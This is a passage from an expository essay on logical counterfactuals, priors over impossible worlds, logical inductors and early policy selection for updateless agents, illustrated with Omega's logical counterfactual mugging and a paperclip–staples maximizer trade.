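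This can't happen when the program under evaluation is the search procedure itself. Drawing on work by Benson-Tilsen (2014), Soares and Fallenstein suppose that the axioms prove the procedure would not select some act. The axioms would then also prove that this act leads to the best outcome. The procedure would have to select either that act, which would contradict the proof, or another act proven to lead to the best outcome. So either the procedure gets the best outcome, or the axioms don't rule out any of its acts and all the proofs it finds are genuine.

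That doesn't help Omega, which has to evaluate someone else's program, or the paperclip maximizer, which has to evaluate the staples maximizer. It also doesn't protect an agent that accepts proofs from others. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (updateless decision theory) describes an agent that checks a proof it is given and acts on it if it validly shows that some act is best. A malicious supplier can give the agent a valid proof in favour of a worse act. The proof's claim about the better act is true only because the agent accepts the proof and therefore never takes that act.

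### Comparing the lengths of proofs

The same trick works with a digit of pi. If the digit is odd, one can calculate it and then derive from "the digit is even" both that the agent pays and that it refuses. These proofs are long for a distant digit because they include its calculation, but a proof that relies on the agent's program may be short. Participants in the LessWrong discussions proposed that Omega accept the consequence with the much shorter proof, provided that this proof is also much shorter than any proof that settles the digit.

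Suppose that it takes 100 lines to prove from "the digit is even" that the agent pays, and at least a million lines to prove that the digit is odd. A proof from the same assumption that the agent refuses must then have roughly 999,900 lines or more, because combining it with the first proof would give a contradiction and so prove that the digit is odd. At most one of the two answers can therefore have a short proof, and possibly neither does if the agent's program is complicated enough.

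Under this rule, the assumption that the digit is even applies to every calculator, inside or outside the agent, as long as there is a short proof that it computes that digit. Omega therefore doesn't have to find the calculation in the agent's code.

The rule gives no answer in Dai's case, because "0 is odd" can be refuted in a line or two, which is shorter than any proof about the agent. It would also give no answer for a distant digit that happened to have a very short proof. One participant asked why an agent should lose the prize because of such a proof, when it could not make the proof about its own behaviour even shorter. Another suggested that a logical coin might have to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. An agent that could see from the start that the "coin" had come up against it would never have committed to paying. The suggestion seems reasonable, but whether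 a fact can serve as a coin would then depend on the agent.

People can sometimes reason sensibly from assumptions that have a short refutation. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* gives the example of early set theory, whose axioms quickly lead to a contradiction. Mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently with these axioms until Bertrand Russell pointed out the contradiction. Rules based on the shortest possible proof do not explain this, because nobody had yet noticed the proof.

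Scott Garrabrant conjectured that, in general, if B has a short enough proof from A, compared with the proof that A is false, then B is what would have happened if A had been true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two possible acts. Act 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. Act 2 always yields 5. The agent takes act 1 only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that act 1 yields 10. Such a proof would also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The agent therefore takes act 2 and gets 5. Intuitively, it would have got 10 from act 1, because Peano arithmetic is consistent.

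However, there is a short proof that act 1 would have yielded 0:

1. Assume that the agent takes act 1.
2. Its search for a proof must then have succeeded.
3. In that case Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem means that it is inconsistent.
4. If it is inconsistent, act 1 yields 0.

If the agent limits the length of its search, this argument remains short, while any proof that act 1 yields 10 must be longer than the limit. The mistake is in the second step, which reasons backwards from the act to its cause. That is logically valid, but someone who asks what would have happened if the agent had acted differently wants to hold the causes fixed and change only the effects. Causal graphs do this by cutting arrows, and proofs have no equivalent. The example concerns an agent's own act, so it does not prove that the rule would fail for a digit of pi, but it does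 show that a short proof does not guarantee a correct counterfactual.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the conjecture by adding the consistency of Peano arithmetic as a premise and comparing the length of the proof of each consequence with that of its denial. The agent then correctly gets 10 from act 1, because the proof that it gets 0 is now longer. But a later update to the post reports a counterexample to this version. *Counterfactual Induction* builds the idea into a variant of the logical inductor, which gives well-defined answers about impossible worlds. But the problem with act 1 was that the short proof gave a definite answer that was wrong.

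### What a definition would have to deliver

Soares and Fallenstein left open which laws of logic a deterministic program would break if it produced a different output, and how breaking them would affect other programs. They were not sure that these questions are meaningful, or that any satisfactory general method for answering them exists. Conditional probability does not avoid the questions, because the probability of B given A is undefined when A has probability zero. An agent still uncertain about the digit can condition on either answer, but once it has calculated the digit, it would have to rely on its earlier probabilities or on a prior that gives weight to inconsistent theories.

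A definition that Omega could use would have to imply either that the agent pays or that it refuses, but not both. It would have to work for programs other than the one doing the evaluation. The false digit should change what calculators show but not how the agent decides, and agents with the same policy should get the same result however they do arithmetic. The definition would also have to specify either how hard a fact must be to settle before it can serve as a coin, or what would happen if 0 were odd.

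In a mugging, it may be enough for Omega to announce its method, such as code surgery or the proof-length rule, because an agent that knows the method can work out what each policy would earn. The paperclip maximizer and the staples maximizer have nobody to choose a method for them. If one uses surgery and the other uses proof lengths, the first may conclude that its partner would have reciprocated while the second concludes that its partner would not have, and then they have no deal.

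## How can an agent have a prior over impossible worlds?

Even if Omega and the agent agree on what would happen if the digit were even, the agent must still decide how much weight to give that case. It needs a logical prior, which assigns probabilities or weights to mathematical statements or theories before the agent has worked out which are true.

### Why consistent theories are not enough

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a method that Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano had already found for spreading probability over all consistent theories. The method starts with a theory that has no axioms and goes through every possible axiom in turn. If the theory so far proves or refutes the axiom, nothing changes. Otherwise, the method adds either the axiom or its negation at random. Every consistent theory with a finite list of axioms has some chance of coming up.

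This prior allows doubt about statements that Peano arithmetic leaves open, but not about a digit of pi. Peano arithmetic settles every digit, so all its consistent extensions agree on the answer, and an agent that accepts arithmetic has to give that answer probability 1.

A real agent also could not calculate such a prior. *Embedded Agency* points out that no computable probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a sound theory. An agent that is uncertain about mathematics must give some probability to inconsistent worlds, because finding out which worlds to rule out takes time. Garrabrant and colleagues count any assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences as a world, and their reasoner can exclude a world only when it conflicts with something already proved.

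Letting in every inconsistent world causes a different problem. According to *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, the only constraint left on probabilities is that they lie between 0 and 1. If an agent gives weight 0.4 to worlds where the digit is odd, 0.4 to worlds where it is not odd, and 0.2 to worlds where it is both, then "odd" and "not odd" each have probability 0.6. The agent would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is odd, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it is not. Only one of the tickets pays out, so the agent is sure to lose 20 cents.

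Elliott (2019) raises a further difficulty in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*. Philosophers often treat a proposition as a set of worlds, but once impossible worlds are included, most of these sets don't correspond to any sentence. For example, the set of worlds where A and B are both true can differ from the set where the sentence "A and B" is true.

A useful prior therefore has to give weight to some inconsistent theories, but mainly to those whose inconsistency is hard to find.

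### Two constructions that failed

The workshop participants first tried Fallenstein and Christiano's procedure with a weaker test. They called a theory locally consistent if it has no short proof of a contradiction. A theory that gets a distant digit of pi wrong can pass, because a proof of the contradiction normally has to include the long calculation of that digit.

But this procedure can get stuck. Suppose "short" means at most 1,000 lines, and adding an axiom A to the current theory leads to a contradiction in 700 lines, while adding its negation leads to one in 600. The procedure can then add neither. Together, the two proofs show that the current theory was already inconsistent, but the theory passed because the combined proof has about 1,300 lines. The original procedure never has this problem, because a fully consistent theory is consistent with either A or its negation. The participants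 considered going back to adjust earlier probabilities, but gave up the idea because the probability of a statement might then have oscillated forever.

Their second construction scores theories by how nearly consistent they are. It starts from the local rules that a consistent theory obeys, such as never containing both a statement and its negation, and gives each rule a probability. A theory's "quality" is the probability that it satisfies a rule drawn at random. The theories may be inconsistent but must be complete, meaning that they contain each statement or its negation. A consistent theory has quality 1, and one that breaks rules with a total probability of 0.001 has quality 0.999. The quality of a statement is the highest quality of any theory that contains it.

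The participants used these scores to define logical counterfactuals. They said that A counterfactually implies B if "A and B" has the same quality as A alone. Intuitively, this means B holds in the most nearly consistent theory that contains A.

The definition fails when there is a tie. Peano arithmetic (PA) neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, so one can add either Con(PA) or its negation without creating a contradiction. Both resulting theories have quality 1, so the definition makes PA counterfactually imply both that it is consistent and that it is not. Omega would have the same problem if there were two equally good theories in which the digit is even, and one implied that the agent pays while the other implied that it does not.

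### Sampling proofs at random

The third construction worked better. It began with the length of spurious proofs, which rely on the agent's not taking an act. These proofs usually have to simulate the whole agent, so they tend to be longer than proofs that follow the effects of the act. The participants wanted shorter proofs to count for more, but they could not fix a probability for each length, because all the relevant proofs in a complicated problem are long and every outcome would have ended up with a probability near zero. They decided to compare rival proofs with one another instead.

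One generates random proofs in Peano arithmetic, with longer proofs less likely, and throws out the invalid ones. Each remaining proof that X implies Y serves as an arrow from X to Y. To find the probability of a utility *u* given an act *a*, one takes all the arrows from "the agent takes *a*" to any statement of the form "the utility is …". The probability is the share of them that end at *u*. If each possible utility has a single proof, with lengths *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on, and *w*(*L*) is the chance of generating a proof of length *L*, then

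P(*u*₁ | *a*) = *w*(*L*₁) / (*w*(*L*₁) + *w*(*L*₂) + …).

Suppose each extra line halves a proof's probability. If a genuine proof has 10 lines and a spurious one has 15, the genuine one is 2^5 = 32 times as likely, so its conclusion has a probability of 32/33, or about 97 per cent. This would still be true if both proofs were a million lines longer. Arithmetic proves only one utility for the act that the agent really takes, so that utility has probability 1.

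This procedure does not require a consistent theory. The participants could add theories such as Peano arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even", give each a weight, and draw proofs from all of them.

If that digit is odd, the added theory proves every statement, by the principle of explosion. *What's the deal with logical uncertainty?* uses this principle to object to giving false statements any probability. Suppose an agent gives probability one half to the 10^100th digit of pi being even and one half to its being odd. One of these claims is false, so it implies every statement, including that the agent will win $1 billion by betting on the digit. Because the false claim has probability one half, the bet would seem worth at least $500 million.

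Random proofs avoid this result. A proof that the agent wins $1 billion must first derive the contradiction, whereas a proof of what the bet really pays does not. If deriving the contradiction takes a million extra lines, the absurd conclusion has only 1/2^1,000,000 of the ordinary one's weight. The agent can estimate the probabilities to any precision from a finite sample of proofs.

### Paying Omega but checking a bet

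The participants wanted an agent that would pay in logical counterfactual mugging but would still calculate the digit if offered a straight bet on it. An agent that compares only acts and gives equal weight to both parities fails this test. If the bet pays $200 when the billionth digit is odd and costs $100 when it is even, the agent expects to gain $50 by accepting, so it accepts without calculating the digit.

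Dai had suggested that an agent should choose which program to run next, rather than which act to take. The participants combined this with their prior in an algorithm that the workshop notes call "UDT1.5". Someone has to supply a program *U*, which calculates how good the outcome is, and a weight for each theory. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Consider each program *B* that the agent could run.
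2. Draw a theory at random according to the weights, then draw a random valid proof in that theory. Do this many times.
3. Keep the proofs of statements of the form "if the agent runs *B*, then *U* returns *u*".
4. Use the share of these proofs that have each value *u* as its probability, and calculate the expected utility of running *B*.
5. Run the program with the highest expected utility, to a good approximation, and return its output. If the agent has made observations, pass them to the program.

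With equal weights for odd and even, and ignoring the cost of calculation, the main options have these expected values:

| Program | Straight bet | Logical counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or pay without calculating | +$50 | +$4,950 |
| Calculate, then accept or pay only if the digit is odd | +$100 | $0 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |

A program that calculates the digit does best in the bet, because it collects $200 if the digit is odd and avoids the loss if it is even. The same program earns nothing in the mugging, because it refuses whenever Omega asks for money.

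The algorithm can plan for both results of a calculation that has only one possible result. In the theory that assumes the digit is even, a short proof shows that a correct calculator will display an even digit. The proof that it will display an odd digit has to include the whole calculation.

According to the notes, UDT1.5 passes the test "given a suitable prior", but giving the two theories equal weight may not be enough. Because step 3 discards irrelevant proofs, a theory loses influence if its relevant proofs are longer. Suppose again that each extra line halves a proof's chance. If it takes seven more lines to prove that a paying agent gets $10,000 in the odd theory than to prove that it loses $100 in the even theory, the odd theory has 1/128 of the even theory's influence. Omega's prize is only 100 times the payment, so the agent would refuse to pay.

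### Later priors

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* keeps the choice between programs but replaces the prior. The new prior draws sentences at random and accepts each one that is consistent with those already accepted. The logic used to check consistency has rules only for provability and for words such as "and" and "not". It has no rules about pi, so the prior can accept "the digit is even" when the digit is odd. But once the agent learns that arithmetic proves the digit is odd, it can exclude every theory in which the digit is even. It can do this whether it found the proof itself or got it from another computer known to use the same logic.

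The aim was a prior that would make an updateless agent behave like an ordinary one whenever impossible worlds are irrelevant to its situation. By its own account, the essay only takes a step towards this. It doesn't show that the probabilities become coherent as the agent proves more theorems. With this prior, a long, unsuccessful search for a proof also doesn't make a statement less likely, though it would for a human mathematician.

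Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote the workshop notes and posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, later tried to use the universal prior, a distribution over sequences of ones and zeros that favours those produced by short programs. cousin_it (2018), in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, numbered all the sentences of arithmetic and set the *n*th bit to 1 if the *n*th sentence is provable and to 0 if it is refutable. The agent would update on each bit as it found proofs, and the prior was supposed to let it use patterns in the known bits to predict the rest.

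Vanessa Kosoy asked for a theorem showing that the universal prior detects patterns of this kind. cousin_it could not find one and retracted the idea. Dai also objected that a short program could search all proofs up to some enormous length, print the right bit for every sentence they settle, and toss a coin for the others. Such programs would fit everything the agent had learned and end up with almost all the weight. Dai thought this would be useless both in theory and in practice.

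Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* says that a "thin" logical prior is still missing. This prior would have to contain enough mathematics to predict what different policies lead to, and it would have to let the agent use later calculations. But refining the prior by thinking for longer must not add new mathematical facts to it, since that would take weight away from worlds where those facts are false. UDT1.5 seems to meet this last condition, because sampling more proofs only improves estimates of probabilities that were fixed from the start.

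According to Benson-Tilsen, facts that the designer builds into an agent at the start do no harm, because nobody can use them for a counterfactual mugging. This partly answers Dai's question about deals that depend on 1 + 1 = 2. An agent built with that fact never gave any weight to worlds where it is false, so it has no such deals to honour. The designer still has to decide which facts to build in, and Benson-Tilsen suspects that the choice of a good prior may depend partly on human judgement.

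### Where the odds come from

For a distant digit of pi, a probability of 50 per cent for each parity seems reasonable. Other facts call for other odds. Suppose Omega uses the first digit of 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. The first digits of large powers like this one follow Benford's law, which gives the digit *d* a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). The odd digits therefore have the following frequencies:

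| First digit | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | All odd digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 30.1% | 12.5% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 60.9% |

The first digit is 2, but an agent that hasn't calculated it should assign a probability of about 61 per cent to the digit being odd.

With a prize of $10,000 this makes no practical difference. But suppose Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even and would have given only $90 if it were odd. If odd and even are equally likely, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $90 − 0.5 × $100 = −$5. If the probability of "odd" is 60.9 per cent, it is worth about $16. An agent that thought Omega equally likely to have used a power of two or a digit of pi would put the probability of "odd" at about 55 per cent, and being an agent that pays would then be worth about $5. The agent can't get these probabilities by examining either world, because the digit is certain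 in each.

In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, one participant argued that nobody can assess a logical coin without knowing why Omega chose it. Omega's reasons are irrelevant when it tosses a fair physical coin, but not when it chooses a digit. Slepnev asked about a world in which the laws of nature make Omega use the millionth digit. The participant replied that one would then have to know where those laws came from.

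Someone else proposed a harder case, in which Omega rewards the agent if the 10^10th digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5. Omega chose the numbers because people have ten fingers, and chose to reward rather than punish because the word "reward" contains an "e", the fifth letter of the alphabet. The participant answered that, if they could verify this, they would treat the reward as having a probability of 0.3, even if Omega had used the 10th digit, which is easy to look up. On this view, what matters is whether Omega chose the question independently of the answer, not how hard the digit is to calculate.

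The participant also suggested that Omega could toss a physical coin to decide whether an odd or even digit wins. That would guarantee a 50% chance of winning, but the agent could have won with the same digit of pi if the coin had landed differently, so winning the prize would no longer require an impossible world.

### Belief or caring

People who agree on the weights in a logical prior may still disagree about what those weights represent. They are usually interpreted as degrees of belief, but *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that they might instead be the "logical degrees of caring" of the agent's creator, meaning how much the creator values what happens under each mathematical possibility.

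Choices alone can't show whether an agent thinks a world is likely or cares a lot about what happens there, because expected utility multiplies the two. Suppose one agent thinks a digit is equally likely to be odd or even and cares equally about both cases. Another thinks even is nine times as likely but cares nine times as much about the odd case. They will make the same choices. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi considers defining probability by a bet whose prize is a happy planet far away, so that nothing else affects its value. Even this would not distinguish the two agents, since the second cares more about planets in worlds where the digit is odd.

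Dai favoured caring as an interpretation of priors over ordinary possible worlds. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers four views:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one we are in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much we care about each.

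A prior held before any evidence should express total ignorance, but Dai found no way to specify one without putting some information into it. Even a prior that favours short programs depends on the choice of programming language. Dai thought this arbitrariness would matter less if the weights on worlds were values, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. The argument is harder to apply to a world where a digit of pi is different, because Dai's fourth view covers only possible worlds.

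One objection to this freedom is that it could be used to defend any theory. The commenter kokotajlod raised it in response to *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (Benya, 2014), which discusses the view that all mathematically possible worlds exist equally and that we merely care more about the simple ones. Someone who believes that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter could say that, in a large enough universe, some copies of them live near such a teapot, and that those are the copies they care about. Scott Garrabrant, who defended the caring view, accepted that there was no objective difference between the two cases.

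The same defence would work for digits of pi. Someone who gave "odd" a weight of 90 per cent for every distant digit would be wrong about half of them. That makes the weights bad if they are beliefs, but if they are values, the person can answer that they care more about worlds with odd digits, and no calculation will prove them wrong.

Nesov objected that an agent could care about mathematical structures but not about the statements that describe them. Caring about a statement would confuse the description with the thing it describes. On this view, an agent could have a prior over structures and might use statements to express it, but the prior would not be over the statements themselves.

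The best reply is that an agent has to choose before it knows which descriptions correspond to anything real. Someone might pay a penny to prevent a disaster that will happen only if a distant digit of pi is odd, and another penny to prevent one that will happen only if it is even. They know one of these payments is for nothing, but they care about the people in danger, and the descriptions "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" are their only way of telling the cases apart. Nesov argued similarly in the discussion of Benya's essay two years later that a mind making decisions has only its map to work with, and that what we call caring about worlds corresponds to the probabilities the map gives to events.

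This reply justifies giving weight to both descriptions while the agent doesn't know the digit. Once the agent has calculated the digit, it knows that one of the descriptions is of an impossible world, and paying to prevent a disaster there would protect nobody. A designer who wants the agent to keep giving weight to that world has to make it care about what happens there anyway.

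## Can logical induction tell an agent when to make such a deal?

The priors described so far assign fixed weights to mathematical theories, whereas a logical inductor changes its probabilities as proofs come in. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A logical inductor can give an agent reasonable odds on a distant digit of pi, which the agent needs before it makes a deal. But it gives no reason to stick to those odds once the agent knows the digit. Several proposals since 2017 have tried to supply such a reason.

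### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a stock market with a share for every sentence of arithmetic. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of one half. Prices change daily as a "deductive process" releases theorems. On day *n* it might release every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

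The traders are computer programs that see the history of prices and place orders to buy and sell. Only efficient traders count, meaning those that work out their orders for day *n* in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader's holdings have a value for each way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems released so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if, over all days, these values have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor.

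Suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and that the theorem is proved on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has at most $5 at risk until then. Afterwards it gains 50 cents on every share it buys, so its profit grows without limit and the market is not a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. If "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is, a trader might buy ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 and are worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling, because at least one of A and B must be true. Prices therefore have to reflect logical connections between sentences as well as the theorems.

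A sentence about its own price could cause trouble, such as one that is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it wasn't would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to vary continuously with prices, so that between a price at which the trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. With this restriction, they proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

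The price of each sentence eventually settles. If it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The price of every theorem tends to $1, and the price of every sentence the axioms refute tends to $0.

### The price of a seven

Suppose a share in each sentence of the form "the *n*th digit of pi is 7" costs 15 cents when the digit is very distant. A trader could then sell one share of each. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader would receive 15 cents per share and pay out 10 cents on average. If the shares cost 5 cents, the trader could make the same profit by buying them. Only a price of about 10 cents leaves the trader nothing to gain, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance.

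Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their example uses digits at positions that grow so fast that nobody could have computed the *n*th of them by day *n*. The price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* then approaches 10 cents. The price of any one sentence may stay near 10 cents for a very long time, but it eventually goes to zero or $1 because the digit is determined by arithmetic. The price of "The digit is even" would likewise go from about 50 cents to zero or $1.

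The market can also assign probabilities to claims about other agents. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of a claim that an opponent cooperates, where the market lets an agent with limited computing power adjust its confidence in the claim while the search for a proof continues. The paperclip maximizer could use such a probability to judge whether the staples maximizer would hand over its universe.

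All these guarantees concern the long run. A trader can win only a limited amount in any finite number of days, so the definition allows any prices on the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and note that it doesn't make decisions. An agent using it would need a separate rule for turning its prices into actions.

### Why the agent takes the 10

The obvious rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility at current prices. An agent that follows it refuses to pay Omega once the price of "the digit is even" has reached $1. An agent with a fixed prior could go back to its starting odds, but a logical inductor has no similar prior. Its prices come from a long history of trading, and those from the first day may be nonsense.

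One might hope that the agent would learn from experience to pay. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a problem in which experience teaches it the opposite. In each of a long series of rounds, the agent sees a hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and takes either 5 or 10. A predictor with far more computing power does not know the bit. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided that the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. With a reward of 100, the possible policies are worth the following amounts:

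| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 5 if the bit is 0, and 10 if it is 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Always take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take 10 if the bit is 0, and 5 if it is 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The agent learns about acts it would not normally choose by trying each of them in a small fraction of rounds. When the bit is 0, there is no reward to win, so taking the 5 earns it 5 less than taking the 10. When the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the predictor expects the agent to do when the bit is 0. The agent's choice when the bit is 1 can't affect that, so taking the 5 again earns it 5 less. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 almost always, and earns 10 a round instead of 57.5.

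The agent loses the reward because it knows the bit, not because the predictor predicts poorly. Garrabrant stipulates that the predictor knows exactly what the agent would do if fed a false bit. If the agent had to act before seeing the bit, the predictor would also foresee its experiments, and experiments with the 5 would earn the reward.

Garrabrant thinks this kind of problem is common. People who know no secret may still refuse to answer questions, despite some social harm to themselves, so that their refusal reveals nothing when they do know one. Poker players accept similar disadvantages. The agent also lacks reflective consistency, because before seeing the bit it would want to commit to taking the 5 on a 0. An updateless agent with a prior of one half on each bit would adopt the policy worth 57.5, but the logical inductor doesn't supply that prior.

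### Universal inductors already know pi

Garrabrant had earlier hoped to supply the prior that an updateless agent needs. *Universal Inductors* describes a variant of the logical inductor that assigns probabilities to infinite strings of ones and zeros and receives no theorems. Its prices form a proper probability distribution on every day, rather than only in the limit. To get beliefs about arithmetic, one matches each sentence with a place in the string and conditions on the theorems proved so far. Conditioning the same distribution on the theorems of a different theory gives beliefs about that theory instead. The distribution before any conditioning looks like the prior Garrabrant wanted.

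However, a universal inductor can still learn to predict the digits of pi when theorems are withheld from it. A short program prints the binary digits of pi, and in the limit the distribution gives substantial weight to any string that a short program can print. Once a long enough initial stretch has matched pi, most of the remaining weight is on strings that continue to match it. A string that follows pi for a trillion places and then departs from it usually needs a longer program, because the program has to specify where the change occurs.

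If the exception takes ten more bits to describe, it gets roughly a thousandth of the weight. Suppose Omega asks for $100 when the digit has its true value and would have paid $10,000 if the digit had been different. Paying then costs about $100 and brings in an expected $10, so an agent that uses this distribution as its prior refuses. Like the prior over consistent theories, this prior allows doubt about axioms but hardly any about a digit of pi.

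A universal inductor that has run for only a short time may still give a distant digit even odds, because it has not yet found the pattern or can't follow it that far. Running it for longer removes this doubt, even without outside information. Benson-Tilsen's thin prior was supposed to rule out doubt that can be removed this way.

### Averaging over many digits

Abram Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) gets an agent to pay without making it doubt the digit. Demski assumes that the agent has a trustworthy source of logical counterfactuals, so it can find out what it would have earned with another strategy. That alone doesn't give the agent a reason to pay, because no sensible counterfactual implies that handing over $100 would make an even digit odd. But the agent can compare how well different strategies do on average over a series of muggings, each using the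 next digit of pi.

The first ten decimals of pi are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5. Seven are odd and three are even, so an agent that always pays would receive $10,000 seven times and lose $100 three times. That is an average gain of $6,970 per digit, while an agent that always refuses would earn nothing. Over the first million decimals, the average falls to about $4,953, close to the $4,950 that an agent would expect from a single digit if it thought odd and even were equally likely.

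Demski's agent works as follows:

1. It starts with a finite list of strategies and uses one of them.
2. Before each problem, it works out the average that every strategy would have earned so far.
3. It switches only if some other strategy's average exceeds that of its current one by more than a small margin ε.

Demski proves that the agent's average ends up within ε of the best strategy's if each strategy's average settles over time and the effects of early mistakes eventually fade. Once the averages have nearly settled, no other strategy can overtake the current one by more than ε, so the agent stops switching. If a single early decision matters forever, the guarantee fails, and the agent ignores that decision's lasting effects.

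A weakness of this approach is that the agent's decision depends on the choice of series. If the series contains only the problems where the digit is even, always paying loses $100 on average and the agent learns to refuse, even though the offer itself is the same. Demski compares the series to an updateless agent's prior, because it determines which possibilities the agent prepares for, and suggests choosing a broad series when in doubt.

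A commenter thought the averaging introduced artificial logical uncertainty. Demski answered that it was more like pretending not to know which problem in the series one is facing. In the series, the agent pays when a digit is even and collects when it is odd, and every digit has its true value. An agent that gets one offer about one digit has no other rounds in which to collect, so the method can favor paying only if someone places the offer in a series that never took place.

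### Choosing a policy early

Demski's later proposal uses a logical inductor's early uncertainty. *Predictable Exploration* (2017) introduced the idea, and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) developed it into policy selection. An agent with *n* steps of computation first runs the inductor for a smaller number of steps, *f*(*n*). It uses the prices at that stage to choose the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy is a program that takes the inductor's prices at step *n* and returns an act. The agent then runs the inductor for the full *n* steps and does what the policy prescribes.

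Suppose a digit takes 1,000 steps to compute. The price of "the digit is even" is 50 cents until step 1,000 and zero or $1 afterwards, and Omega makes its usual offer much later. The result depends on when the agent fixes its policy.

| Policy fixed at | Price of "even" at that point | Policy towards Omega's request | Result if even | Result if odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 50 cents | Pay | −$100 | +$10,000 |
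| Step 10,000 | Zero or $1 | Refuse if the digit is even | $0 | $0 |

At step 100, paying has the higher expected value, so the agent commits to paying. By the time Omega asks, the agent knows that the digit is even, but its policy is to pay anyway. Whether it still has a good reason to follow that policy is a separate question.

An agent that waits until step 10,000 gets no prize even if the digit is odd, because if the digit had been even, the agent would presumably have found out at step 1,000 and refused.

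An agent that chooses its policy early can still use what it computes later. The policy it picks at step 100 can wait for the later price before accepting a straight bet, so policy selection passes both tests that the workshop participants set for UDT1.5. One reader suggested looking for muggings at the very start and immediately committing to ignore the coin. Demski replied that the earliest prices are too poor for the agent to recognize a mugging. Information also doesn't divide neatly into what to ignore and what to use, so the agent has to decide how to react to it.

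The procedure also avoids some of the trouble with logical counterfactuals, because at step 100 the agent can still condition on either parity. Demski doubts that there is one correct account of what would have happened. Each stage of computation gives its own account, and some match our intuitions better than others.

An early choice also helps when another agent is predicting the choice. In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller sum behind. The agent has more computing power and can work out what the predictor has already done, which tempts it to take both the box and the smaller sum. If the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice, the predictor will respond to that policy, so the agent does best by choosing to leave the smaller sum.

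The same condition applies to trade. If the staples maximizer can run for a few hundred steps, it can reproduce a choice made at step 100, but not one made at step 10,000. It must also make its own choice early, because if it waits until step 10,000 and the digit is even, it will already know that it has control and will keep its universe. A paperclip maximizer that foresaw this would gain nothing by committing at step 100. Demski expected the game between two such agents to change dramatically if they used different functions *f*, but did not work out how.

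### How early is early enough?

Fixing the policy at an earlier step lets the agent make deals over easier facts, but it also means relying on worse prices. Suppose that Omega charges $2,000 if a digit is not 7 and would have paid $10,000 if it were. If the price of "the digit is 7" is still 50 cents at step 20, a policy of paying appears to be worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $2,000 = $4,000, and the agent commits to it. By step 100 the price might have fallen to 10 cents, which makes the same policy worth 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $2,000 = −$800, and the agent would then refuse. An agent that chooses too early can therefore lose money by its own later estimate of the odds, before it has computed the digit.

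Choosing which policies to compare causes a similar problem. The list must grow so that it eventually includes the best policy. But if it grows too quickly, the policy that looks best will usually be one whose value the early prices overestimate. Demski therefore lets the list grow slowly enough for traders to detect the error and bet against it.

The more slowly *f* grows, the longer the agent must wait for better judgement. If *f*(*n*) is the square root of *n*, an agent with a million steps chooses its policy at step 1,000. If *f*(*n*) is the logarithm of *n* to base 2, it chooses at about step 20, and it would need 2^1,000 steps in all to choose at step 1,000. Demski regards this as a real trade-off. In a mugging over an easier coin, the agent has to take crazier possibilities seriously. Demski calls policy selection "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on which *f* to use.

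In the comments on the post, Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier stage could make the decision. If each stage were the square root of the next, step 32 would determine how to use the prices at step 1,000, which would determine how to use those at step 1,000,000. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about which facts to ignore. An AI could give up control to "entities which we don't think of as existing" if it ignores too much, or miss out on cooperation across many universes if it ignores too little. The staples maximizer in the impossible world seems to be both an entity of that kind and a potential partner in such cooperation.

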